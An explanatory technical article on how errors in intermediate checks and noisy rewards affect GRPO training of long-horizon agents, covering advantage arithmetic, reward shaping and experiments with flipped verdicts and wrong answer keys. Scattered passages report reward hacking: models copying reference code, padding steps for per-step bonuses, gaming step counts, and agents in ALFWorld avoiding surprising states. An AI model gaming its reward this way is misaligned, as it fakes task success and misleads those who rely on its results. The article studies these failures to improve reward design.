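# When noisy intermediate checks help or harm the training of long-horizon agents

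## How an agent is trained and where an intermediate check enters

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and making the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Developers now use it to train language models that work as agents. An agent reads text, issues a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it submits its work or reaches its length limit. Each round is called a step, and a long-horizon task is one that takes many steps.

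A coding agent that receives a bug report and a repository (a software project's files and tests) may spend 200 steps searching the code, running programs and editing files before it submits a fix. Runs of about this length are ordinary. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports a median of 150 steps for the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE, a benchmark of feature requests for real repositories.

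The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next action. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. At the end of a bug-repair rollout, a set of tests normally checks the result. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the bug-fixing agent's reward starts at 1 if its fix passes both the tests that the bug had caused to fail and the tests that protect existing behaviour, and at 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the finished task counts as a success, so the agent gets one number for 200 steps of work.

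Developers therefore add intermediate checks, which are automatic judgements of a step or of partial work, made before or alongside the final verdict. Examples include a linter (a program that flags suspicious code), an incomplete test suite, a measure of whether a search found relevant documents, and a second model that grades a step. These checks use few resources, but they make mistakes. How much a mistake harms training depends on how the training method uses the reward.

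### What GRPO does with a reward

Much agent training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close descendant of it. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Earlier methods trained a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt was going. GRPO drops that model and compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. Each rollout gets an advantage:

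advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

The update then makes everything the agent wrote in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose eight rollouts attempt to fix the bug and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the advantage estimate reduces to a single number for the whole attempt if the reward arrives only at the end and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. So if a successful agent spent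 60 steps in the wrong file, GRPO reinforces those steps as strongly as the edit that fixed the bug. Over many groups, the effect on useless steps should average out because they also appear in failures, but this takes many rollouts.

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from eight long attempts. When each rollout succeeds with probability q, a group of eight has identical outcomes, and so no learning signal, with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. Mehta and colleagues put this at 43% for a task with a 10% success rate and 66% for one with a 5% success rate. Larger groups are less likely to have identical outcomes, but Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) show in *Explorer-Zero* that group size has to grow roughly as 1/q to keep the share of such groups low. Keeping that share below one in ten takes 45 rollouts per task at a 5%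 success rate and 230 at 1%.

In practice, trainers discard groups whose rollouts all have the same outcome. *DAPO* (2025) made this a standard procedure, in which the trainer keeps sampling tasks until the batch holds only groups with mixed outcomes. This can waste more than half the rollouts. In the software-repair runs in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used eight rollouts per task and 64 groups per batch, an average of 25.9 groups per batch had mixed outcomes for a 14-billion-parameter model and 30.9 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

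The main argument for intermediate checks is that the rollouts in an all-fail group are rarely equally bad. Among Kimi's failed DeepSWE runs, Mehta and colleagues found that the median run still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. A reward for partial work can rank such failures. Liu and colleagues rewarded failed rollouts according to the share of subtasks they had completed, so an all-fail group gives no learning signal only if every rollout completed the same number. If failed rollouts complete none, one or two subtasks with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the chance that an all-fail group of eight gives no signal falls from 100% to 0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸, or about 0.4%. In their training runs on AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday applications, the share of rollouts with zero reward ended near 22% with subtask rewards and 39% without. The two runs also trained on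 different generated tasks, so the subtask rewards may not account for the whole difference.

The same arithmetic makes mistaken checks dangerous in groups where every rollout fails. If one of eight failing rollouts receives 0.01 from a mistaken check and the others receive nothing, its advantage is +2.65. That is exactly the advantage it would have had as the group's only real success, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write programs for graphics processors, reports a case of this kind, in which smaller models often copied the reference implementation instead of writing their own. Where none of the models' own programs worked, the copies were probably the only rollouts with a positive reward, and the normalization reinforced them disproportionately. Such copying is an example of reward hacking, which means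 earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is computed, without doing the intended task.

### Two kinds of error and one index

A false positive occurs when a check accepts wrong work, and a false negative occurs when it rejects correct work. Youden's index, J, combines the two error rates. It is the share of correct work that a check accepts minus the share of wrong work that it accepts. A perfect check has J = 1, while a check that decides by coin toss or approves everything has J = 0. A check that accepts 90% of correct work and 30% of wrong work has J = 0.6, as does a stricter check that accepts 60% of correct work and no wrong work.

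*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a fallible check supplies a yes-or-no reward in GRPO, the expected advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If half the rollouts are correct, a perfect check gives a gap of 1/0.5 = 2. With the same share correct, the lenient check above accepts 60% of all rollouts, so the standard deviation is 0.49 and the gap shrinks to about 1.22. This smaller gap still favors correct rollouts. The sign of J largely determines whether training improves or degrades the model.

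J leaves out three things that matter for agents: how common useful steps are, how much of the work the check can judge, and whether its errors are random or systematic. If only a tenth of an agent's steps are useful, the lenient check correctly approves 9% of all steps and wrongly approves 27%, so three in four approvals go to useless steps. A check's coverage is the share of steps or requirements it can judge at all. A linter, for example, can't judge whether the agent is editing the right function. A random error is drawn afresh each time and doesn't depend on anything about the model's output except whether it was right. A systematic error recurs whenever the work has a certain feature, and a model can learn to produce that feature.

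### Five uses for the same verdict

The least intrusive way to use an intermediate check is to show its verdict to the agent as feedback and leave the reward unchanged. For example, the agent reads a compiler error and edits its code again, but the outcome reward still determines what training reinforces. A wrong verdict wastes steps and sometimes causes the agent to fail the task. *SWE-Master* describes agents that wrote excessively strict tests for their own fixes, got false negatives, and never submitted. Feedback can also reveal to the agent what is being checked. Mehta and colleagues kept the tests for the requested behaviour hidden so that the agent could not write code just to pass them.

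A check can also select training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one of the methods that *DeepSeekMath* compares, the model produces many answers and learns to imitate only those that pass a check. A false negative removes a correct answer from the training data, which matters little when correct answers are plentiful but more when they are rare. If a wrong answer passes the check, the model learns to imitate it just as it does the correct ones.

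The simplest way to get a training signal from a group of rollouts that all fail is to add the check's score to each rollout's total reward. GRPO then compares only these totals, so a rollout with an extra 0.3 gets the same credit whether the 0.3 came from one decisive edit or from six steps that the check approved by chance.

To make that distinction, the trainer has to credit single steps. In the step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a trained model called a process reward model scores each step. The trainer normalizes these scores across the whole group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. GiGPO, a later method that *TAPO* (2026) summarizes, finds steps in different rollouts where the agents faced the same observation, compares what followed, and adds this step-level advantage to the one for the whole rollout. Crediting single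 steps makes the best use of a good check, but it also means that a false positive directly reinforces the step that the check misjudged.

The last use of a check is as a condition on the final reward. Mehta and colleagues set the reward to the fraction of requested checks that a rollout satisfied, or to zero if the agent had broken any existing test. A rollout that met 3 of 12 requirements and broke nothing received 0.25, while one that met all 12 but broke one of 100 existing tests received zero. The agent therefore could not make up for breaking old behaviour by adding new behaviour. When such a gate misses a broken test (a false positive), the reward is the same as it would have been without the gate. False negatives, where a test fails although the agent broke nothing, do more harm, and they accumulate with the number of tests. If each of 100 tests fails spuriously once in a thousand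 runs, the gate gives zero reward to 9.5% of the rollouts that broke nothing. At one failure in a hundred, it does so to 63%.

### Why the number of steps matters

The reward an agent can collect from mistaken approvals grows with the length of the task. Suppose the agent earns 1 for fixing a bug and 0.05 for every step that a check approves, and the check wrongly approves 10% of useless steps. An agent that takes 200 useless steps collects, on average, 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1.0, which equals the reward for fixing the bug. If it gave up after 20 steps, it would collect an average of 0.1.

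Successful rollouts also collect bonuses, so a failure does not automatically score higher than a success. But each additional useless step adds 0.005 to the expected reward, so an agent that has fixed the bug by step 40 gains another 0.8 on average by filling the remaining 160 steps with useless actions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer attempts and delayed endings. Bonuses given once per milestone do not accumulate in this way, although they can still change which attempt training favours.

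Chance variation also accumulates over a rollout. The number of wrong approvals in 200 useless steps has a standard deviation of about 4.2, which amounts to 0.21 in reward. The rewards of eight equally worthless rollouts would differ by roughly that much, and GRPO would scale the differences up to full-sized advantages. If the errors are random, their effects average out over many groups and only make training noisier. Cutting the bonus a hundredfold would not help in an all-fail group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which restores the scale.

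Rewarding the average step score instead of the sum removes the direct incentive to add steps, but models can still exploit the reward in other ways. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports models that split simple operations into many trivial sub-steps to raise the share marked correct. Under a different formula, models packed the entire solution into one step and scored one out of one. *Stop Summation* (2025) traces a similar collapse to the choice of baseline. Subtracting an average at every step penalized answers with more steps, until the model wrote a single enormous step. The models in both papers trained on reasoning problems, where the model decides what counts as a step. A coding agent has less control over this because each command is a step, but it can still issue pointless commands.

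### Payments that cancel out

The problem predates language models. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a simulated cyclist earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

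The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s of the task a score Φ(s), its potential, and pay a step from s to s′ the amount γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting, γ = 1, and the payments over a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T add up to

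[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential of the final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever path the agent took.

Suppose the coding agent's potential is the share of ten relevant tests that currently pass, and four pass at the start. An edit that raises the share to 0.7 gives a reward of 0.3. Breaking those three tests gives −0.3 and repairing them gives 0.3 again, so repeating the cycle adds no net reward. When the agent submits with nine tests passing, the potential drops from 0.9 to zero, so the last of these rewards is −0.9. They total −0.4, as they do for every other rollout of this task.

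Ng and colleagues proved that such added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. In outline, Klassen's version of the proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the best achievable value of each action, which gives the same equation for the task with the added rewards. The value of every action available in a state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Conversely, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can make a worse policy look best.

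The guarantee requires the added rewards to use the same discount as the task's own rewards, and the terminal potential to be zero. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states these conditions for a version whose potentials may depend on the whole history of an attempt. Without discounting, every attempt must also be certain to end. In its basic form, the theorem also needs a potential that stays fixed while the policy changes. Language-model agents can meet all these conditions. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the theorem for a system that steers such agents, but its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere, which leaves only the reward for the final result.

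This scheme looks ideal for a noisy check because the check doesn't have to be accurate. If it scores a hopeless state at 0.9, it adds too much reward when the agent enters that state and subtracts all of it when the agent leaves. Even random errors cancel, as long as the trainer scores each state once, uses that score for both entry and exit, and uses the same starting-state score for all rollouts.

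But under GRPO the benefit cancels too. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so shaping subtracts the same 0.4 from each total. With two successes in eight, the rewards are 0.6 and −0.4, the mean is −0.15, the standard deviation is still 0.433, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight fail, every total is −0.4, so every advantage is zero and the group still provides no training signal. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain this by showing that shaping produces the same updates as giving the learner better initial estimates of what each action is worth. GRPO keeps no such estimates.

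One way to avoid this is to let the final state keep its potential. The total is then Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so failed attempts that pass more tests rank higher. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) arrives at this form, in which the rewards for a whole response reduce to a bonus for its final state. But this is ordinary partial credit, so if the check scores the final state wrongly, no later reward cancels the error.

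Otherwise shaping can act only through the credit given to single steps. If the trainer credits each step with all the reward from that step onward, the total is R − Φ(s), where R is the outcome reward and s is the state before the step. Success then counts for 0.1 from a state that the check scored at 0.9 but 0.8 from a state scored at 0.2, so credit moves towards steps taken when the prospects looked poor. Because Φ(s) is fixed before the agent chooses its action, errors in it add noise without favouring any action, but the scheme also cannot, on average, teach the agent which failing action was better. Crediting a step only with its own shaping reward, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), does teach that, since the edit that repaired three tests gets +0.3 even in a failed rollout. However, the edit's credit then excludes the later shaping rewards that would cancel this gain, so a step that benefits from a false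 positive keeps the undeserved credit.

Normalization can also disrupt the cancellation. The step-by-step GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's average mark from each step's mark before summing, which leaves a remainder that grows with the number of steps still to come.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a reward that resembles potential-based shaping but does not meet its conditions. Agents performed household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation with at most 50 steps per attempt, and received a reward of 10 for a success. At each step they also predicted their next observation and received a bonus of a tenth of the change in their accuracy, so these bonuses could total at most 0.1 per rollout. The potential depended on the policy's own predictions and did not end at zero. The software also normalized the rewards of single steps in one pool instead of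 normalizing the rollouts' totals. All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the division by the standard deviation failed. In ALFWorld, prediction accuracy rose to 100% while task success fell to about zero, because the agents had learned to stay where nothing unexpected happened. Making the bonus ten times smaller changed nothing. Removing only the division brought success to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the bonus and 52.6% with neither, so the bonus itself did not measurably improve success.

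The models had at most 8 billion parameters and many of the settings had a single run, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 0% and 50% is large. Wang also removed the predictions from the reward and instead trained the 4-billion-parameter model to write the correct ones as ordinary text. None of those ALFWorld runs collapsed, and average success rose above the baseline. It rose about as much when Wang shuffled the predictions so that they no longer matched their situations.

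## Test results flipped at random

The best evidence that training tolerates a fallible check comes from experiments in which researchers randomly flip some of an accurate check's results. They know the exact error rates and can still use the accurate check to evaluate the trained model. The tasks are short, such as writing a small Python function or answering a maths question, and the model gets a reward only for the finished answer.

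### Why any positive J should be enough

The theoretical case rests on the formula from the previous section, in which the advantage gap between correct and wrong rollouts is J divided by the standard deviation of the reward. It takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that a share c of the rollouts for a task are correct. The check accepts a share t of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones, so J = t − f. Accepted rollouts get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0. The mean reward is therefore m = ct + (1 − c)f, and the standard deviation is σ = √(m(1 − m)). In a large group, the expected advantages are

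correct rollout: (t − m)/σ

wrong rollout: (f − m)/σ

Subtracting the second from the first removes m and leaves (t − f)/σ, which is J/σ.

Rad and colleagues turned this gap into an equation for how the share of wrong answers, w, changes during training. In its simplest form, the model chooses between a correct and a wrong answer, and a single adjustable score determines the probability of each. For small updates of size η,

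rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

One factor of w(1 − w) comes from the average update to the score, which is small when nearly all answers are of the same kind. The other comes from the link between score and probability, since a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the score changes. All these factors are positive, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of J. Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. When J is zero, the average update is zero and the model drifts.

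In this theory, noise with a positive J affects only the speed of learning. Errors of 20% in both directions give J = 0.6. If half the rollouts are correct, σ stays at 0.5, so the model learns at 60% of the normal speed and reaches the same final result. A developer could then make up for a poor check by training for longer.

The result holds only if the model already solves the task occasionally, because the equation gives no movement at w = 1. It also requires that the trainer not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Many training recipes include such a penalty, called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Rad and colleagues show that w then settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. A noisier check weakens that pull, so w settles at a higher value and the final accuracy is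 lower.

### What happened on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, using 10,239 programming problems with unit tests (checks that a program gives the right output for given inputs). They used groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty, and they chose at random, independently for each rollout, whether to flip its verdict. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

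| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Training switched from helping the model to harming it at the point the theory predicts. The model still learned something from a check that rejected 70% of correct programs, but training with a check slightly worse than chance ruined it. Some of that damage may have come from the training software giving zero reward to answers over the length limit, since a deteriorating model may write more of them.

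The experiment is weaker evidence that noise leaves the final result unchanged. The noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether more training would have closed the gap.

The two runs with J = 0.3 also differ, and the formula helps explain why. At the start, when 12.8% of programs are correct, the check that accepts 70% of wrong programs approves 74% of all rollouts, and only about one in six of those is correct. The check that rejects 70% of correct programs approves just 4% of rollouts, all of them correct. The second check therefore has a smaller σ and a larger advantage gap, but its benefit is limited in groups of eight because it rejects every rollout in 73% of them, and those groups provide no training signal. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the gap is 0.75 for the check with only false negatives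 and 0.60 for the check with only false positives, compared with 2.26 for a perfect check.

This ordering reverses once the model solves more than half of its tasks. If 70% of rollouts are correct, a 30% false-negative rate gives a large-group gap of 1.40 and a 30% false-positive rate gives 1.72. Long agent tasks often have low success rates, so false positives should do more harm there than false negatives, even when they are random.

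### Flipping a whole group at once

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, asked whether it matters which verdicts flip together. They trained mainly Qwen3 8B on MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), with 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests a program passed. "Correct" here means correct according to those tests, which some wrong programs also pass.

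For each problem, the 16 rollouts and three tests form a grid of 48 results. Plesner and colleagues flipped these results in units of four different sizes: a single result, all three results of one rollout, one test's results across all 16 rollouts, or the entire grid. Each unit flipped with probability p, regardless of whether its results were passes or fails. The table shows the final validation reward at p = 10%. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

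| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The entire grid | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all rollouts | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests of one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test of one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of the runs flipped the entire grid. Averaged over two evaluations late in training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 with clean rewards and stayed within 1 point of that at every flip rate tested up to and including 20%. It lost about 2 points at 30%, scoring 0.870, and 8.4 points at 40%. At 50% the average fell to 0.355, below the model's score of 0.487 before training, although the runs differed widely.

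These losses are imprecise because each setting had only three to six runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 at 20% noise, and from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 0.2 at 30%. Both intervals include zero, and they leave out the uncertainty from using only 90 validation problems.

The arithmetic of GRPO explains why flipping a whole group does so little harm. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, and the group's mean μ becomes 1 − μ. The distance from the mean changes from r − μ to (1 − r) − (1 − μ) = −(r − μ), while the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage A therefore turns into −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

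(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p)A

In a group of eight with two successes, the clean advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. With p = 20%, they average +1.04 and −0.35 over many flips. The average update is 40% smaller but points in the same direction, as it does for any p below 50%. (GRPO also caps how far one batch can move the model, and the simple scaling breaks down once updates reach the cap.)

The average matters only if training can average over many draws of the noise. Plesner and colleagues redrew the flips each time a problem came up. With 48 problems per batch and about 260 batches, each of the 374 problems came up about 33 times. At 20% noise, a problem's rewards were flipped about 7 of those times and correct about 26 times.

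Flipping whole groups also avoids a problem that random errors in real checks would cause. If all 16 rollouts fail, flipping the grid makes them all pass, so their rewards are still identical and every advantage is still zero. If each rollout's verdict flips separately with probability 10%, at least one of the 16 flips in 81% of such groups, and GRPO reinforces the failures that were marked as passes. All four ways of flipping give each rollout the same expected reward, but not the same expected advantage, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that the flips themselves can change. The lower scores for single-rollout flips in the table fit this explanation, although there are too few runs to establish it.

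The model may also be less tolerant of noise than it appears. An answer without a code block received −0.25, and the noise never affected this penalty. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before it produced any code, so some of its improvement came from learning to finish its answers. The penalty gave it a reliable signal for this at any noise level. Plesner and colleagues could not separate this improvement from better programming.

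The experiments also included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. The best scores were 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 at 5% noise and 0.603 at 30%, compared with 0.540 before training. Each setting had only one run and training used a different algorithm, so this is only weak evidence that the tolerance for noise extends beyond code.

### A language model in place of the tests

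Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the policy's validation reward peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. This pattern is consistent with reward hacking, but they did not identify any trick the policy had learned.

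Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct programs they saw, but the smaller 4B judge had lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of the programs it accepted were correct. This doesn't show that it failed because it accepted too many wrong programs, since precision also depends on how many of the programs are correct. A judge that accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones has a precision of 95% if 80% of the programs are correct, but only 53% if 20% are. Plesner and colleagues measured each judge on programs written by the policy trained with it, so a worse policy would have lowered its judge's precision even if the judge's error rates had not changed.

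Changing the judge changed both how often errors occurred and which programs they affected, and each judge had only one run. To isolate the cause, one would have to score a fixed set of programs with both judges, then train with random errors at the measured rates. If random errors at the 4B judge's rates did little damage, the cause would be the pattern of its errors.

### The dispute over spurious rewards

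The claim that models can learn from very bad rewards became prominent with *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by Rulin Shao and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

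Random rewards have J = 0, so by the theory above, the model should only have drifted. The gains also depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, GRPO's cap on how much each token's probability can change. If the cap allows a rise of 20%, it can limit increases for rare tokens but never for a token with a probability of 0.9, because a 20% rise would take that probability above 1. Random updates can then favour whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen tends to reason through maths problems in code, which works well for it.

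Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a problem from the first 60% of its text for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group found that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also points to what models learned before reinforcement learning. Additional pretraining on mathematical text made Llama respond to this kind of training much as Qwen does.

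All three explanations concern abilities that Qwen already had, so the result is poor evidence that random rewards can teach a model something new.

The results in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) fit the theory better. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% flipped, the model did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% noise, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

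### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined another of Shao and colleagues' experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had trained on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, yet it scored within 5 points of what it scored when trained on correct keys. These supposedly wrong keys were answers that the model had given and a checker had marked incorrect. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of them and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize a different way of writing the same answer.

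They then screened the whole set with GPT-5 models and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems whose keys were wrong. After training on these, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box, so the remaining gains over the untrained model probably came from learning the answer format. Training on keys drawn at random left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started.

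This correction undermines the claim that models learn well from entirely wrong answer keys. It doesn't explain the gains from random rewards, because that experiment didn't use answer keys.

Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. In their maths experiments, accuracy losses grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answer keys to 9.8 points with 100%. The loss at the low end is close to what Plesner and colleagues found. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because "50% noise" means something different in each. When a key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer to that problem but accepts only the one wrong answer that matches the key. If half the keys are wrong, the average false-negative rate is about 50%, but the average false-positive rate is much lower, so the average J stays above zero. If half the groups are flipped, J is exactly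 zero. This would explain why GRPO and its variants lost only 3 to 7 points with half the keys wrong, while Qwen3 8B lost over 50 points with half its groups flipped.

A wrong key gives the same wrong verdict every time the problem comes up, so repetition reinforces the mistake, whereas random flips tend to average out. The wrong keys in this experiment were also answers that the model was already inclined to give, and it earned on average 149% more reward during training on them than during training on correct keys.

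The experiment closest to agent work used human errors. Zhu and Kang took 600 problems from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model must translate into database queries, and found that 372 of them needed correction. The models could revise their queries over several turns, but the reward depended only on the final answer. It was 1 if the query returned the same results as the reference query, −1 if the answer lacked the required solution tags, and 0 otherwise. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original problems than on the corrected ones, which is a substantial loss. Such errors may be more typical of real training data than random flips are.

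### Whether more rollouts make up for noise

If noise only slows learning, more computation should make up for it. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They tried every combination of false-positive and false-negative rates from 0% to 50%, in steps of 10 points, with 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem.

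More rollouts helped at every noise level but did not close the gap with noise-free training. According to a formula fitted to the larger model's final accuracy, error rates of 40% in both directions lower accuracy by about 18 points, while going from 8 to 32 rollouts raises it by about 7. In additional runs with up to 64 rollouts, more computation sometimes compensated for the noise. The larger model scored higher with 30% noise and 64 rollouts than with no noise and 4 rollouts, but this took 16 times as many rollouts, which could also have been used in the noise-free run.

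The study does not refute the theory of Rad and colleagues, which predicts a lasting loss when the trainer uses a KL penalty, as this one did. The study also varied the number of rollouts per problem, whereas the theory concerns the number of training steps. Each run made a single pass through the data, although Mitsuhashi and colleagues report that the training reward had levelled off well before the end. Developers usually have a fixed budget and often use a KL penalty, so the practical finding still holds for them. A noisy check lowers accuracy, and a few times more rollouts don't make up the difference.

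Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but their fitted formulas support this only weakly. For the larger model, the formula predicts that a 30% rate of either error alone would raise accuracy by about 8 points, which suggests that it fits badly when there is little noise. For the smaller model, the formula predicts that 30% false positives would lower accuracy by 6 points and 30% false negatives would lower it by 2. They ran each setting only once, so the results don't establish which type of error does more harm.

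### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a check errs can adjust the training to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived two such corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They had in mind errors such as a checker rejecting 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3.

The backward correction changes the rewards so that, on average, they equal those of a perfect check. It replaces each reward r with (r − f)/J, where f is the false-positive rate. Take a check that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, so that J = 0.6. An accepted answer now gets (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.1)/0.6 = −0.167. The averages are

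correct answer: 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.167) = 1

wrong answer: 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.167) = 0

This requires knowing both error rates, and it amplifies chance variation when the check is poor. With J = 0.1, the rewards for an accepted and a rejected answer differ by 10 instead of 1, so a single wrong verdict moves the model much further.

The forward correction only makes the average update point in the right direction, and for this it needs just the false-negative rate. For the same check, it is enough to give accepted answers a weight of +0.3 (the false-negative rate) and rejected answers a weight of −0.7 (that rate minus 1). The averages are then

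correct answer: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0

wrong answer: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.6

Training penalizes wrong answers and on average neither rewards nor penalizes correct ones, so probability shifts towards the correct ones. With a false-positive rate of 25%, the average would still be 0 for correct answers and would be −0.45 for wrong ones. The update would be smaller but in the same direction, so the developer does not need to know the false-positive rate.

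GRPO's normalization cancels any shift or rescaling that applies to a whole group, so it would completely undo a backward correction applied beforehand. Gupta and Joshi note that the trainer therefore has to apply either correction after normalizing.

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test with planted false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With the natural errors of real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) developed a similar correction in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. It uses error rates estimated from labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points on maths problems.

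Both methods assume that the check errs at the same rate on every problem. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true overall rate of wrong answer keys, and it still did not help. No individual problem has that error rate, because the checker makes almost no errors when the key is right and rejects every correct answer when the key is wrong.

### From answers to steps

All these experiments reward a finished answer, so they don't directly test intermediate checks. Zhu and Kang leave rewards for intermediate steps as an open question. Gupta and Joshi's 58 studies include audits of the checks used for agents, but none examines how errors in those checks affect training. The tolerance for flipped results would carry over to intermediate checks only if several conditions held.

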